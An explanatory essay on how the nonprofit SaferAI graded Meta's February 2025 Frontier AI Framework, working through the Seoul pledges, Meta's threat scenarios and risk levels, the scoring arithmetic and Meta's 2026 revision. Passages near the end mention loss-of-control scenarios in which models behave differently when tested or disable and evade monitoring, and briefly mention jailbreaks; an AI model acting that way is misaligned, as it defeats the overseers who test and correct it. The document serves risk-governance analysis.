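# How SaferAI graded Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025

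## Meta's Seoul pledge and the framework it published

SaferAI, a French nonprofit that works on risk management, scored Meta's Frontier AI Framework at 22% in July 2025. In the March 2026 version of SaferAI's paper, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored it at 21%.

SaferAI graded Meta's safety framework. A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable AI models. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy are other examples. Meta (2025) published version 1.1 of its framework on 3 February 2025, days before the AI Action Summit in Paris. In Seoul the previous May, it had agreed to publish one by that summit. At the time, Meta released its main language models, the Llama series, with open weights, so outsiders could download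 the trained models and run them on their own machines.

### What the signatories promised

On 21 May 2024, the first day of the AI Seoul Summit, the British and South Korean governments announced the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a set of voluntary pledges that Meta and fifteen other companies had agreed to. The text has eight numbered paragraphs and sets no penalty for a company that ignores the pledges.

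The signatories promised to assess the risks of their frontier models across the life cycle, including before deployment, and to consider how well their safeguards work. They promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", to explain how they had chosen those thresholds, and to give specific examples of situations that would cross them. They also had to describe in advance what they would do if a model reached a threshold. They undertook not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard could bring its risk back below the threshold. Each company was to publish a safety framework by the summit in France to show how it had done all this. Other paragraphs of the pledge cover internal accountability, public transparency, and the role of governments, academics and civil society in the companies' assessments.

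The pledge let companies base a threshold on a model's capabilities, an estimate of risk, safeguards or the setting in which people would use the model, and it did not list dangers that every framework had to cover. It set one condition on the thresholds, that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." The governments did not specify whether only the company should be able to assess this or an outsider as well.

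In the UK government's press release for the day, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, talked mainly about Llama 3, open-source safety tools and wider access to the technology, and did not mention thresholds. Meta nevertheless produced them on time. Stelling and colleagues count it among twelve companies that published a framework as promised, and they list six others that made the promise but did not keep it. The count measures only whether companies met the deadline, which a company could do with a very thin document.

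### From outcomes to threat scenarios

The 2025 framework covers only catastrophic outcomes that could result directly from developing or releasing a frontier model. Meta describes it as one component of a wider governance programme, so Meta may address elsewhere subjects that the framework omits. The framework is slightly inconsistent about which models it covers. Its introduction applies it to models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, which is the Seoul wording, but its appendix defines frontier AI as models that exceed them, which would exclude a model that only matched its rivals.

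Meta starts with a list of disasters and works backwards to the capabilities that would cause them. It calls this an outcomes-led approach and gives two reasons for it. First, the same capability can serve good and bad ends, so a threshold on capability alone would also apply to harmless models. Second, capabilities change quickly, while the events people want to prevent stay much the same.

An outcome must meet four criteria to get onto the list. There must be an identifiable causal path to it, with at least one step that Meta can simulate. The harm must be large, devastating and potentially irreversible. The outcome must be "net new", meaning that nobody can bring it about today at that scale, at that cost or with that level of skill. Finally, the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy once it has begun.

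Six outcomes passed, three in cybersecurity and three in the chemical and biological domain. Cyber 1 is the automated compromise of a well-defended corporate network. Cyber 2 is the automated discovery and exploitation of critical unknown flaws in popular software before defenders can patch them. Cyber 3 is widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud and scams. CB 1 is the spread of known medium-impact weapons to people of low or moderate skill. CB 2 is the spread of high-impact biological weapons to highly skilled groups, and CB 3 is such groups' development of biological weapons with new properties.

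Meta describes eight threat scenarios, one or two for each outcome. A threat scenario is a way someone could use a model to bring about the outcome. For each scenario, Meta gives examples of "enabling capabilities", the skills a model would need for the scenario to work. It withholds the detailed steps, saying it is still working out how to balance transparency against security.

Testing then runs in two stages. Meta's evaluators first check an early version of the model for the enabling capabilities. If these are missing or weak, training continues and the evaluators monitor whether progress matches expectations, using a "reference class" of comparable models. If the capabilities are present, the evaluators test whether the model could carry out the scenario. They may run an uplift study, which compares people who have the new model with a control group that has only existing resources.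 Reviewers then assess the risk that remains with safeguards in place, and a leadership team approves the release, asks for more testing or requires more safeguards.

Meta's reasoning about its threat scenarios has a gap. In one passage, Meta calls a threat scenario an essential part of the path to the outcome, and concludes that a model that cannot enable the scenario cannot be used to reach the outcome. That follows if every attacker must carry out the scenario. But elsewhere Meta describes its scenarios as "potentially sufficient" to produce the outcome. If a scenario is only one sufficient route, closing it leaves the other routes open. The framework contains no argument that the eight scenarios cover every route.

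### The three risk levels

Meta sorts models into three levels, according to how much help they would give to someone attempting a threat scenario.

| Level | Test | Meta's response | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | No significant uplift towards a threat scenario | Release, with safeguards that depend on the evaluations and the type of release | Depends on the type of release |
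| High | Significant uplift, but the model does not enable any scenario | No release; safeguards to bring the risk down to moderate | A core research team, with protections against hacking and theft |
| Critical | The model would uniquely enable at least one scenario, and safeguards cannot remove the risk in the planned deployment | Stop development | A small number of experts, with protections as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable |

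The exact wording of Meta's test for a critical model matters because it determines when Meta has to stop development. Meta classes a model as critical if it "would uniquely enable the execution of at least one of the threat scenarios" that Meta has identified, and if the risk cannot be mitigated in the proposed deployment. According to the appendix, a model meets the "uniquely" condition when "a specified threat scenario would not occur without this particular model".

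Read literally, this makes a model's danger depend on what else is available. Suppose a rival has already released a model capable of everything in Cyber 1, and Meta then trains one just as capable. The scenario could now occur without Meta's model, so that model does not uniquely enable it and is not critical. Nor does it fit the high level, which is for models that do not enable any scenario, because this one does. It may even count as moderate. The control group in an uplift study has access to existing AI models, and people with Meta's new model might show no significant uplift over a group that already has the rival's. Meta may not intend this result, but nothing in the definitions prevents it. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, also found it unclear how to interpret "uniquely", and SaferAI made the relative standard one of its objections.

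Meta's commitment to "stop development" also allows development to resume. When a model appears to meet the critical test, Meta pauses, applies what safeguards it can, and runs a new threat-modelling exercise to check whether an attacker would still face other barriers to causing the catastrophe. If it finds one, it adds the barrier to the framework as a new threat scenario and tests the model again, and the model can then move down to high. If it finds none, development stays on hold until Meta has adequate safeguards. The exercise is sensible in one respect, since breaking into a network is only one part of causing a disaster. But the signatories in Seoul referred to "pre-defined thresholds", and this process lets Meta change the threshold after a model has crossed it.

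Meta's security promise is also, oddly, weaker at the critical risk level, where a theft would do the most harm. There it promises protections against hacking and theft only as far as they are feasible and "commercially practicable", though it promises them without qualification at the high risk level.

None of the levels has a numerical threshold. Meta explains in a footnote that the science of evaluation is not yet robust enough to provide definitive quantitative measures of uplift. Its experts therefore judge whether uplift is significant, with third parties "where appropriate", and senior decision-makers approve the final assessment. Meta's explanation is probably a fair account of testing in early 2025. But relying on judgment means that an outsider with all of Meta's test results could not tell which level a model belonged to, which is hard to reconcile with the Seoul condition that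 it should be possible to assess a breach.

### SaferAI's terms, applied to Cyber 1

SaferAI is based in France, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), and it compares AI companies' safety frameworks with practice in older high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Its researchers rated each framework against 65 criteria, using terms from an earlier paper by SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, and colleagues. Meta does not use these terms, so the graders had to decide which passages in its framework correspond to each one. Cyber 1 is a convenient example of how they did this.

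A risk tolerance is the most risk a company says it will accept. Stelling and colleagues would ideally like it expressed as a probability and a severity over a period of time, such as a chance below 1% of more than $500 million in economic damage per year. For Cyber 1, Meta gives only an outcome it must strive to prevent, the automated compromise of a well-defended corporate network. SaferAI treats such outcomes as a qualitative risk tolerance. Meta doesn't specify how probable it would allow this outcome to become or how much damage it has in mind.

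A key risk indicator (KRI) is a measurable sign of how high a risk is, with a threshold that triggers action. For AI models, the sign is usually a capability. Meta's example for Cyber 1 is the ability to solve difficult security-competition exercises as reliably as a professional. Its thresholds are the phrases that separate the risk levels, "significant uplift" for high and "uniquely enable" for critical, rather than a pass mark on a fixed set of exercises. SaferAI grades these phrases as KRI thresholds.

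A key control indicator, or KCI, is a measurable sign of how well a model's safeguards work. Once a model crosses a KRI threshold, its safeguards must reach a matching KCI threshold. If a model gave significant uplift towards Cyber 1, Meta would restrict it to a core research team and reduce the risk to "moderate levels". SaferAI reads the restriction on access as one KCI threshold and the reduction to moderate as another. The first is fairly concrete, but the second is much less so, because Meta defines moderate as the absence of significant uplift, which its own experts judge. By contrast, Stelling and colleagues suggest a threshold under which fewer than 1% of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) succeed.

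KCIs are targets, and SaferAI sorts the safeguards meant to meet them into three kinds. Containment measures are security controls that stop a model from being stolen or escaping, such as encryption, network isolation and limits on staff access. They would matter for Cyber 1 because a thief who copied the model could use it for attacks without any of Meta's restrictions. Meta does not describe its controls beyond the rules on who may have access.

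Deployment measures are safeguards against misuse of a model that is already in use. Meta's examples include fine-tuning (further training, here to make the model refuse harmful requests), misuse filters, sanctions screening, blocking by location and staged release. Meta does not tie any of them to Cyber 1 or to a particular risk level. Some work only if Meta runs the model itself. A filter on its servers, for example, has no effect once a user has downloaded the weights. Meta lists better monitoring of open models after release as future research.

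Assurance processes show that a model with dangerous capabilities will not itself cause harm, for example by measuring its tendency to do so or by inspecting its internal workings for signs of deception. In Meta's Cyber 1, a human attacker uses the model as a tool. An assurance process would address the risk that a model with the same skills might begin such an attack without being asked. The 2025 framework has no such threat scenario. It says only that Meta's tests should account for capabilities, such as deception, that could make the results unreliable. The Center for AI Policy also observed that the framework deals exclusively with misuse. Meta first made loss of control a separate risk domain in the replacement, its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*.

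## How SaferAI scored the framework and published the result

SaferAI's grading method and terms come from *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), by Siméon Campos and colleagues. A company first sets its risk tolerance. It then derives paired KRI and KCI thresholds from that tolerance through risk modelling, an analysis of how a danger could turn into actual harm. The tolerance and a KRI threshold together determine the minimum standard the company's safeguards have to reach. If the company settles for less, it has in effect accepted more risk than it said it would.

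SaferAI's researchers turned this method into 65 criteria in four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total. Risk identification covers the dangers a company considers, its search for unknown ones and its risk modelling. Risk analysis and evaluation covers the tolerance and the paired thresholds. Risk treatment covers the safeguards and the monitoring after release. Risk governance covers who makes decisions, who checks them and what the company tells outsiders. Stelling and colleagues derive the criteria from the paper by Campos and colleagues, though they note that the criteria resemble some provisions of the EU's AI code of practice. According to MLex's *AI companies’ risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find* (2025), however, SaferAI scored companies against texts such as that code and the G7's Hiroshima Process.

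### How a passage earns a score

Each criterion has a checklist. One criterion, for example, requires a company to define its risk tolerance at least qualitatively for all risks. To satisfy it, a framework must clearly state the most risk the company will accept in each domain. The company could give an amount of economic damage for cybersecurity and a number of deaths for chemical and biological risks, but describing a scenario is also enough. The graders then choose one of seven scores.

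| Score | What the graders found in the framework |
|---|---|
| 0% | No mention of the subject |
| 10% | A bare acknowledgement, with almost no detail |
| 25% | Some sign that the company has begun to think about it, but few details |
| 50% | A structured approach with important gaps |
| 75% | Substantial detail with minor gaps |
| 90% | Comprehensive detail, including unusual cases |
| 100% | An exemplary treatment in every respect |

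The steps are smaller at the ends of the scale than in the middle. Stelling and colleagues explain that it takes more precision to tell a missing practice from a barely present one than to separate two middling ones. The graders read a company's framework but do not inspect what the company does, so a high score means that the company has described a practice fully and committed to it. Stelling and colleagues' full definitions could mislead readers on this point because they refer several times to "implementation". Semafor likewise explained 100% as meaning that a company had implemented its safeguards in an exemplary way.

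The graders count only the framework itself as evidence. They ignore research papers and model cards, the documents in which companies describe a particular model and how they tested it. Stelling and colleagues give three reasons. A framework is a formal commitment to continue a practice, whereas a model card may only record what a company did once. Some companies also publish far more than others, so counting these documents could favour larger companies. And model cards vary in depth, even between models from the same company. They give the example of Anthropic, which described open-ended red-teaming (attempts to find a model's flaws without a fixed list of what to look for) in a 2022 paper. If Anthropic's current framework doesn't include the practice, an outsider cannot tell whether the company still does it. Likewise, tests that Meta reported when it released a Llama model earn it no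 credit unless the framework commits Meta to running such tests.

The graders also give less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will". They regard a framework as a way to set a company's practices before a danger arises, so that staff, regulators and the public can compare what the company does with what it promised. Optional wording makes that comparison harder. Outside auditing can partly make up for this, because an auditor can check what a company does even without a firm promise. Some criteria give credit for such auditing. On a few criteria, a company can earn the full score in either of two ways, and the graders count the better result. For example, a company with weak evaluations of its own can still earn the full score if it commissions good ones from a third party.

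One researcher gave Meta and the other eleven companies their first scores for risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, and risk treatment, and a second did the same for governance. Two more then reviewed every score to check that the reasons were sound and that the team had treated the companies alike. If a company changed its framework during the assessment, the team rescored the affected criteria and rechecked the other companies' scores.

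### From the criteria to a percentage

In the March 2026 paper, Meta scored 23%, 27%, 20% and 15% on the four dimensions, in the order given above. These average 21.25%, which rounds to Meta's total of 21%.

The dimension scores are harder to work out because the criteria within a dimension do not all count equally. Two score sheets from July 2025 let readers follow the calculation for half of Meta's grade. *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) and *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) were published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has its own index of AI companies' safety. The scores are almost certainly SaferAI's. The sheets do not name SaferAI, but they use its dimensions and its numbering of the criteria, and Meta's 15% for governance is the same as in SaferAI's paper.

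On the sheet, Meta scored 36% for risk analysis and evaluation. Setting a risk tolerance counts for 35% of this dimension, and turning the tolerance into thresholds and commitments counts for 65%. The second part has four components, weighted 30%, 30%, 20% and 20%, so they count for 19.5%, 19.5%, 13% and 13% of the whole dimension.

| Component | Meta's score | Share of the dimension | Points added |
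|---|---|---|---|
| Risk tolerance | 24% | 35% | 8.4 |
| KRIs | 33% | 19.5% | 6.4 |
| KCIs | 17.5% | 19.5% | 3.4 |
| Thresholds grounded in risk modelling | 50% | 13% | 6.5 |
| Policy of halting development if safeguards fall short | 90% | 13% | 11.7 |
| Total | | | 36.4 |

Meta scored 24% for risk tolerance, earning credit on only one criterion. It got 90% for defining a tolerance in words, because the graders accepted its catastrophic outcomes as one. It got zero for including probabilities in the tolerance and zero for also quantifying severity. The three criteria count equally, so they average 30%, and this average makes up four-fifths of the risk tolerance score. The remaining fifth depends on how the company arrived at its tolerance, for example whether it consulted the public or regulators. Meta got zero there too, which leaves a total of four-fifths of 30%, or 24%.

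The KCI score has three parts. For containment, Meta scored 75% for thresholds stated in words and 0% for numerical ones, an average of 37.5%. For deployment, it scored 25% and 0% on the same two measures, an average of 12.5%. It scored 0% for assurance processes. Weighted at 35%, 35% and 30%, these parts give 17.5%, rounded to 18% in the sheet. The KRI score is the only one that readers cannot reproduce, because the scores and weights printed under it do not produce the printed 33%. The table uses the 33%.

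More than half of Meta's 36.4 points in this dimension came from two criteria, the halting policy (11.7) and the risk tolerance stated in words (8.4). Meta did well on both because its framework names the outcomes Meta wants to prevent and requires it to stop development at the critical level.

The governance sheet works in the same way, with six parts.

| Part of governance | Meta's score | Weight | Points added |
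|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-making | 30% | 25% | 7.5 |
| Advice and challenge | 21% | 20% | 4.2 |
| Audit | 5% | 20% | 1.0 |
| Oversight | 0% | 20% | 0.0 |
| Culture | 3% | 10% | 0.3 |
| Transparency | 33% | 5% | 1.7 |
| Total | | | 14.7 |

Meta's highest score here was 75%, for having a defined procedure for deciding whether to go ahead with a model. It scored 10% for involving external auditors and 0% for oversight of risk decisions, whether by a board committee or by a body outside the board.

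Because of these weights, the 65 scores do not count equally toward the total. With equal weights, each criterion would be worth about 1.5%. The halting policy is worth 3.25%, and each of the three transparency criteria is worth about 0.4%, so ten more points on the halting policy would raise Meta's total roughly eight times as much as ten more points on one transparency criterion.

### Why there is a 21% and a 22%

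The March 2026 paper contains two totals for Meta. The main text lists Meta's score for risk analysis and evaluation as 27%, which gives a total of 21%. An appendix table lists it as 30%, which raises the average of the four scores to 22%.

The likely cause is the criterion on halting development, for which Meta has 50% in the main text and 75% in the appendix. If the criterion still has its July 2025 weight of 13% of the dimension, the 25-point difference adds 3.25 points to the dimension score. That matches the gap between 27% and 30%, allowing for rounding. It also adds 0.8 of a point to the total, just enough to raise it from 21.25% to 22.06%. I infer from this arithmetic that the authors probably revised the criterion's score and updated only one of the two tables, but I can't tell which score they settled on.

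One step on one criterion can therefore change Meta's published grade. Such a step is also about the size of Meta's lead over Google DeepMind, whose four scores in the main text average 20.5%, 0.75 percentage points below Meta's average.

The 22% from July 2025 and the 22% in the appendix come from different sets of scores. The July sheets give Meta 36% for risk analysis and evaluation and 90% for the halting policy, while the appendix gives 30% and 75%. Since Meta's governance score in July was 15% and its total rounded to 22%, its scores for risk identification and risk treatment must have added up to between 35 and 39. In the March 2026 paper they add up to 43. Meta's total hardly moved between the two editions because its score for risk analysis and evaluation fell by nine points (six, if the appendix is right) while its scores for risk identification and risk treatment together rose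 by between four and eight.

None of this can be due to Meta, because SaferAI graded the same document both times. The graders must have changed how they read it or what they required. If the halting policy's score fell from 90% to 50%, that accounts for about five of the nine points, so other criteria must have dropped as well. Stricter requirements may be one reason. In July, the criterion on defining a risk tolerance in words applied to "most" risks, and in the 2026 paper it applies to "all" of them. Consistent with this, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all scored five to ten points lower for risk analysis and evaluation in 2026 than in July 2025. But some of those companies may have changed their frameworks in the meantime, so their lower scores are weaker evidence of a change in grading than Meta's.

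### From "very weak" to 21%

SaferAI published its first ratings in October 2024, four months before Meta had a framework. Chow (2024) covered them for TIME in *Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Says*. SaferAI's researchers rated six companies from 0 to 5 on how they tested their models for flaws, modelled threats and reduced risks. Anthropic came first with 2.2, which SaferAI called "moderate". OpenAI and Google DeepMind were rated "weak", Meta and Mistral "very weak", and xAI scored 0. Campos described the ratings as a stopgap until governments did their own assessments.

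Meta's 2024 score converts to 14%, according to MLex, which would be 0.7 out of 5. Semafor reported that Google DeepMind scored twice as high as Meta in that edition, so its score must have been about 28%.

In July 2025 SaferAI gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. None of them earned a label better than "weak". Meta had gained eight points and passed Google DeepMind, which had lost about as many. Campos told Semafor that at first the companies had not even written down their plans. He thought writing them down was a big step for many of the companies, but said many plans were still far from what experts would consider adequate.

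Meta's rise from 14% in 2024 to 22% in 2025 does not measure how much it improved, because SaferAI changed what it graded. In 2024 the graders used everything a company had made public, including research papers and the reports it published with its models. By 2025 they were grading only the frameworks. Semafor described the 2024 edition as the same analysis applied to earlier frameworks, but that cannot be right for Meta, which had no framework then, so its 14% must have rested on other documents. The change of method probably also explains part of Google DeepMind's fall, since a company that publishes a lot of research would no longer get credit for it. Anthropic's score fell too, from the equivalent of 44%.

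SaferAI published its full method and the reasons for its scores in a paper first released in December 2025 and revised in March 2026. By then the comparison covered the twelve companies that had published a framework after the Seoul summit. Meta came fourth, behind Anthropic with 34%, OpenAI with 33% and G42, an Emirati company, with 24%. The median was 18%. SaferAI says it now keeps the method fixed so that readers can follow a company's score over time. Meta's scores can so far be compared only between July 2025 and March 2026, and the change in its score for risk analysis and evaluation suggests that the grading was still changing during that period.

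### Whether SaferAI wrote a separate commentary

SaferAI has sometimes written at length about a single company's framework, as in its January 2024 essay on OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The short survey of existing reviews in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) includes SaferAI's comparison of that framework with Anthropic's policy. At the time, only four companies had a safety framework, and Meta was not one of them.

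Searches found no similar SaferAI commentary on Meta's framework, but they also returned no pages from SaferAI's website, so one may exist there. The Center for AI Policy published a standalone commentary, *Meta’s Frontier AI Framework* (2025), dated three days after Meta published the framework. The Center welcomed Meta's acknowledgement that some models may be too dangerous to release.

The closest thing to a SaferAI commentary on Meta's framework is in the appendix to SaferAI's paper. The appendix summarizes Meta's results and gives the graders' reasons for each of its 65 scores, with quotations from the framework and suggestions for improving it. The reasons and suggestions for all twelve companies total more than 100,000 words. If they were divided evenly, Meta's share would be over 8,000 words, or nearly 130 per criterion.

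## How far the score can be relied on

The 21% score reasonably summarizes how much Meta promised in its 2025 framework, judged by a demanding standard. It is a less reliable guide to what Meta does and to how Meta compares with the companies ranked next to it. Meta replaced the framework in April 2026, the month after SaferAI revised its paper, so the score does not describe Meta's newer framework.

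### Promises, practice and quality

Meta may manage risk better than its framework suggests. Stelling and colleagues concede that they may underrate a company with strong practices and little documentation, but they say they chose practices that companies ought to document in public. They accept that detailed promises may expose a company to legal liability, but they see that exposure as part of the accountability a framework is meant to provide. In their view, a low score means that the framework, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management. Their argument is a good defence of grading the document, but it does not show that a company with a low score is less careful than one with a higher score.

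A company can also do less than it promised. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card after promising in its framework to share evaluation results. They add that public ratings may tempt companies to make strong promises mainly for their reputation. Without independent audits, outsiders can't tell whether a company is doing more or less than it promised, and Meta's 2025 framework scored only 10% for external auditors. A Californian law, SB 53, puts some pressure on companies by fining large developers up to $1 million each time they violate their own frameworks. But it is legally unclear what counts as a violation, and the fines may also encourage companies to make vague promises, which are harder to break.

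The score is also a weak guide to the quality of a company's processes. SaferAI's graders check whether a company describes a process, and give more credit for detail, but they don't check whether the process would work. A company could earn good marks for having capability thresholds even if it set them too high to catch a dangerous model, or for promising outside audits even if it then chose auditors without enough expertise or independence. Stelling and colleagues say their method cannot detect such flaws, because doing so would require internal documents and test data.

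Meta's halting policy scored 90% in July 2025 and at least 50% in the March 2026 paper, even though the "uniquely enable" test means that a rival's earlier release could prevent the policy from ever applying.

### How much depends on the graders' judgement

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable graders might disagree, especially where a company's wording is ambiguous or does not fit the criteria neatly. They discussed the scores until few disagreements remained, but the reviewers were checking a colleague's scores rather than grading the frameworks afresh, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. They also published the quotations and reasons behind each score. This is a stronger safeguard, because a reader who rejects a score can change it and recalculate the total.

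For a rough estimate, suppose that each of the 65 scores is typically wrong by 15 points, that the errors are independent, and that the criteria count equally. Most of the errors cancel out, so a company's total is typically wrong by about two points (15 divided by the square root of 65), and the gap between two companies by nearly three. On these assumptions, Meta's one-point lead over Google DeepMind is far too small to show which framework is better, and its three-point deficit to G42 is not much more informative. Its 13-point deficit to Anthropic is much too large for such errors to explain. Graders who were too strict throughout could lower the totals by more than two points, but they would lower every company's total, so the ranking would mostly stay the same.

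### What to compare 21% with

SaferAI's criteria draw on industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance, which have had decades to develop their practices. Stelling and colleagues call the criteria an "aspirational benchmark", which they chose because regulators, investors and the public may expect as much assurance from AI companies as from those industries. A score of 21% is therefore better judged against the other companies' scores than as a mark in an exam that a well-prepared student could pass.

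| Dimension | Meta | Median | Best company | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 23% | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 27% | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 28% |
| Risk treatment | 20% | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Risk governance | 15% | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Total | 21% | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 51% |

The peer ceiling is the score a company would get if it matched the highest-scoring company on each criterion. Stelling and colleagues use it to argue that companies could do much better without waiting for new methods. Meta scored slightly above the median, but its score is only about two-fifths of the peer ceiling.

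Meta's governance score, the ninth highest of the twelve, is the hardest of its scores to excuse. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, whereas risk analysis for AI may need methods that researchers are still developing.

The ceiling is approximate. It uses the highest of twelve scores on each criterion, so scores that the graders set too high inflate it. The 28% ceiling for risk analysis and evaluation also looks like a mistake. It equals OpenAI's score, which would make sense only if hardly any company beat OpenAI on any criterion in that dimension. In the other three dimensions, the ceiling is at least 13 points above the best company's score. Meta's score in the paper's appendix is 30%, which is above the ceiling and should be impossible. If the true ceiling for this dimension is higher, the overall ceiling of 51% is too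 low.

SaferAI also has a conflict of interest, because it helped write the framework of G42, which ranks just above Meta with 24%. The paper discloses this. G42 would have an advantage even if the graders were fair, because its advisers knew what SaferAI looks for. Its lead over Meta comes mainly from governance, where it scored 38%. Meta scored higher on risk identification and on risk analysis and evaluation. Removing G42 would move Meta from fourth of twelve to third of eleven but leave Meta's percentage and the median unchanged.

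### Why other graders rank Meta lower

AI Lab Watch, a project by Zach Stein-Perlman that rates AI companies' safety practices, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while SaferAI gives them 20% and 21%. Stelling and colleagues say the scores differ because SaferAI counts only commitments in the companies' frameworks, while AI Lab Watch also considers such things as safety research and model cards. In the frameworks, they found that Meta had made more explicit commitments on risk modelling and more detailed ones on monitoring after release. Google DeepMind relied more on optional wording, such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

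The Future of Life Institute's grades partly support this explanation, as Meta seems to look better when graders concentrate on its framework. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, gave Meta an overall D. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, raised that to a D+, against a C for Google DeepMind. Meta's best grade in any of the 2026 edition's six subject areas was a C- for its safety frameworks.

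But Google DeepMind still got a C for its own framework, one step above Meta, even though the Institute's reviewers used SaferAI's indicators and drew on evidence that SaferAI had supplied. So the scope of the assessment can't fully explain the difference. Part of the explanation may be that the reviewers read newer versions of both companies' frameworks, from April 2026. They also chose how much weight to give each indicator, whereas SaferAI's weights are fixed. And they looked beyond the text of the frameworks. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had not published one, but each got a D- in this area, partly because they have dedicated safety teams.

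The reviewers' comments on Meta are fairly close to SaferAI's. They praised its "strong threat modeling" but thought its treatment of chemical and biological risks inadequate, and criticised the framework for giving the board no power over deployment decisions. Both organisations consider Meta's and Google DeepMind's frameworks similar in quality but disagree about which is slightly better, so Meta's place above Google DeepMind is not very important.

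### Keeping the pledge and having an adequate framework

A low grade is not evidence that Meta broke the promise it made in Seoul. Stelling and colleagues count both Meta and Cohere among the companies that kept the promise to publish a framework, and Cohere's scored 8%.

SaferAI's standard for an adequate framework is much stricter than the Seoul commitments. For example, Meta scored zero on whether its risk tolerance included probabilities. The commitments didn't require probabilities, because they let companies base their thresholds on a model's capabilities instead, so Meta can lose those marks without breaking the commitments.

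Meta published its framework on time, but the pledge also set conditions on content, such as having thresholds whose breach can be assessed. SaferAI's percentage doesn't establish whether Meta met those conditions, because it reflects both the vagueness of Meta's thresholds and many weaknesses unrelated to the pledge.

### Meta's 2026 framework

Version 2 of Meta's framework, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, is dated 7 April 2026. Meta announced it the next day, together with a safety report on its Muse Spark model. The announcement, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), calls the new version "significantly updated and more rigorous".

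It is unclear whether Meta has replied to SaferAI's rating. Meta does not mention SaferAI in the new framework's change log. One passage, on giving the official in charge of risk enough "human, financial, and computational resources", closely follows the wording of the EU's code of practice, so regulation may have influenced the revision more than SaferAI did.

A search found no SaferAI score for version 2, but one may exist, because the Future of Life Institute reports that SaferAI updated its ratings as of July 2026. The Institute also says Meta last updated version 1.1 on 14 July 2025. Meta's change log has no entry between February 2025 and April 2026, but if Meta did change the text in July 2025, that could explain some of the difference between SaferAI's two sets of scores.

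Several of SaferAI's criticisms no longer fully apply. One was that companies measure risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry. Meta has largely replaced "uniquely enable" with "substantially contribute", which it defines as being a material factor in an outcome. A model can be a material factor even if a rival's model could do the same. In the cybersecurity scenarios, Meta now compares costs with what would be feasible without any frontier AI. But its uplift studies still have the old problem, because the control group may use existing AI models. "Uniquely enable" is also still one of two ways to reach the critical level.

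SaferAI also found that companies had done very little about loss of control, and Meta's 2025 framework had no threat scenario for it. Version 2 has four, covering AI development that outpaces Meta's ability to test its models, models that behave differently when tested, and models that disable or evade monitoring. Meta first checks for relatively simple abilities, such as completing software tasks that would take a professional at least two hours. Models that pass take harder tests, such as whether they can do the research of a senior engineer at Meta. The safeguards are less developed. Meta plans to write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe, before its models reach the more dangerous capabilities, but it does not set out what those arguments would be.

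The new version also includes numerical thresholds. In cybersecurity, Meta gives a model ten attempts at each of a set of simple hacking exercises. If the success rate is below 75% in every category, Meta treats the model as moderate risk or lower. Otherwise it provisionally rates the model high and withholds that deployment until it has run more realistic tests. For biological weapons, Meta's example of a standard for its safeguards is that the model must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on a test called BioTIER, and at least 40% of the time when testers attack the safeguards. Attackers could therefore get unsafe answers to as many as 60% of the test's questions. SaferAI's example of a good threshold was that fewer than 1% of jailbreaks succeed. Under SaferAI's method, Meta could still gain marks just for stating a number.

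Meta has not put numbers on the harm it would accept, and refers instead to "large-scale casualties or significant financial loss." By comparison, OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, according to the Future of Life Institute.

Governance has changed the most on paper. In the July 2025 scores in the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Governance* (2025), Meta received 10% for naming the people responsible for each risk and 0% for having an executive risk officer. Meta now makes its Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk responsible for assigning risk levels and deciding on deployment. It also promises to report on each release, closed or open, and to protect employees who report violations. But this oversight is not independent, because the director works under the Chief AI Officer, who must approve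 any deployment. The Future of Life Institute recommends that Meta set up a way to audit the framework.

### Whether Meta weakened its promise to stop

The Future of Life Institute found that Meta had weakened its pause pledge, as had Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At the critical level, Meta changed its response from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations". The accompanying table allows development only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", which Meta does not define there. In the main text, which is stricter, Meta says it will continue development only once it has finished its risk assessments and validated safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower.

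Read strictly, that wording still requires a halt while the safeguards are missing, and the 2025 framework also let development resume once Meta had adequate ones. Meta has also widened the critical level to include models that could substantially contribute to a threat scenario during development. Even so, the Institute's finding seems right, because an instruction to stop is clearer than permission to continue on conditions, particularly when Meta decides whether it has met them. Meta promises to justify its changes in the change log but gives no reason there for this one.

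This change would not show up much in a new total because of how SaferAI weights its criteria. If the July 2025 weights still apply and Meta's score for its halting policy fell to zero from the 50% given in the main text of the March 2026 paper, Meta would lose 1.6 points. It would gain almost exactly as much if its scores for naming risk owners and for having an executive risk officer both rose to 75%. These scores are hypothetical, but they show that Meta could drop its halting policy, improve on those two criteria, and still score 21% overall.
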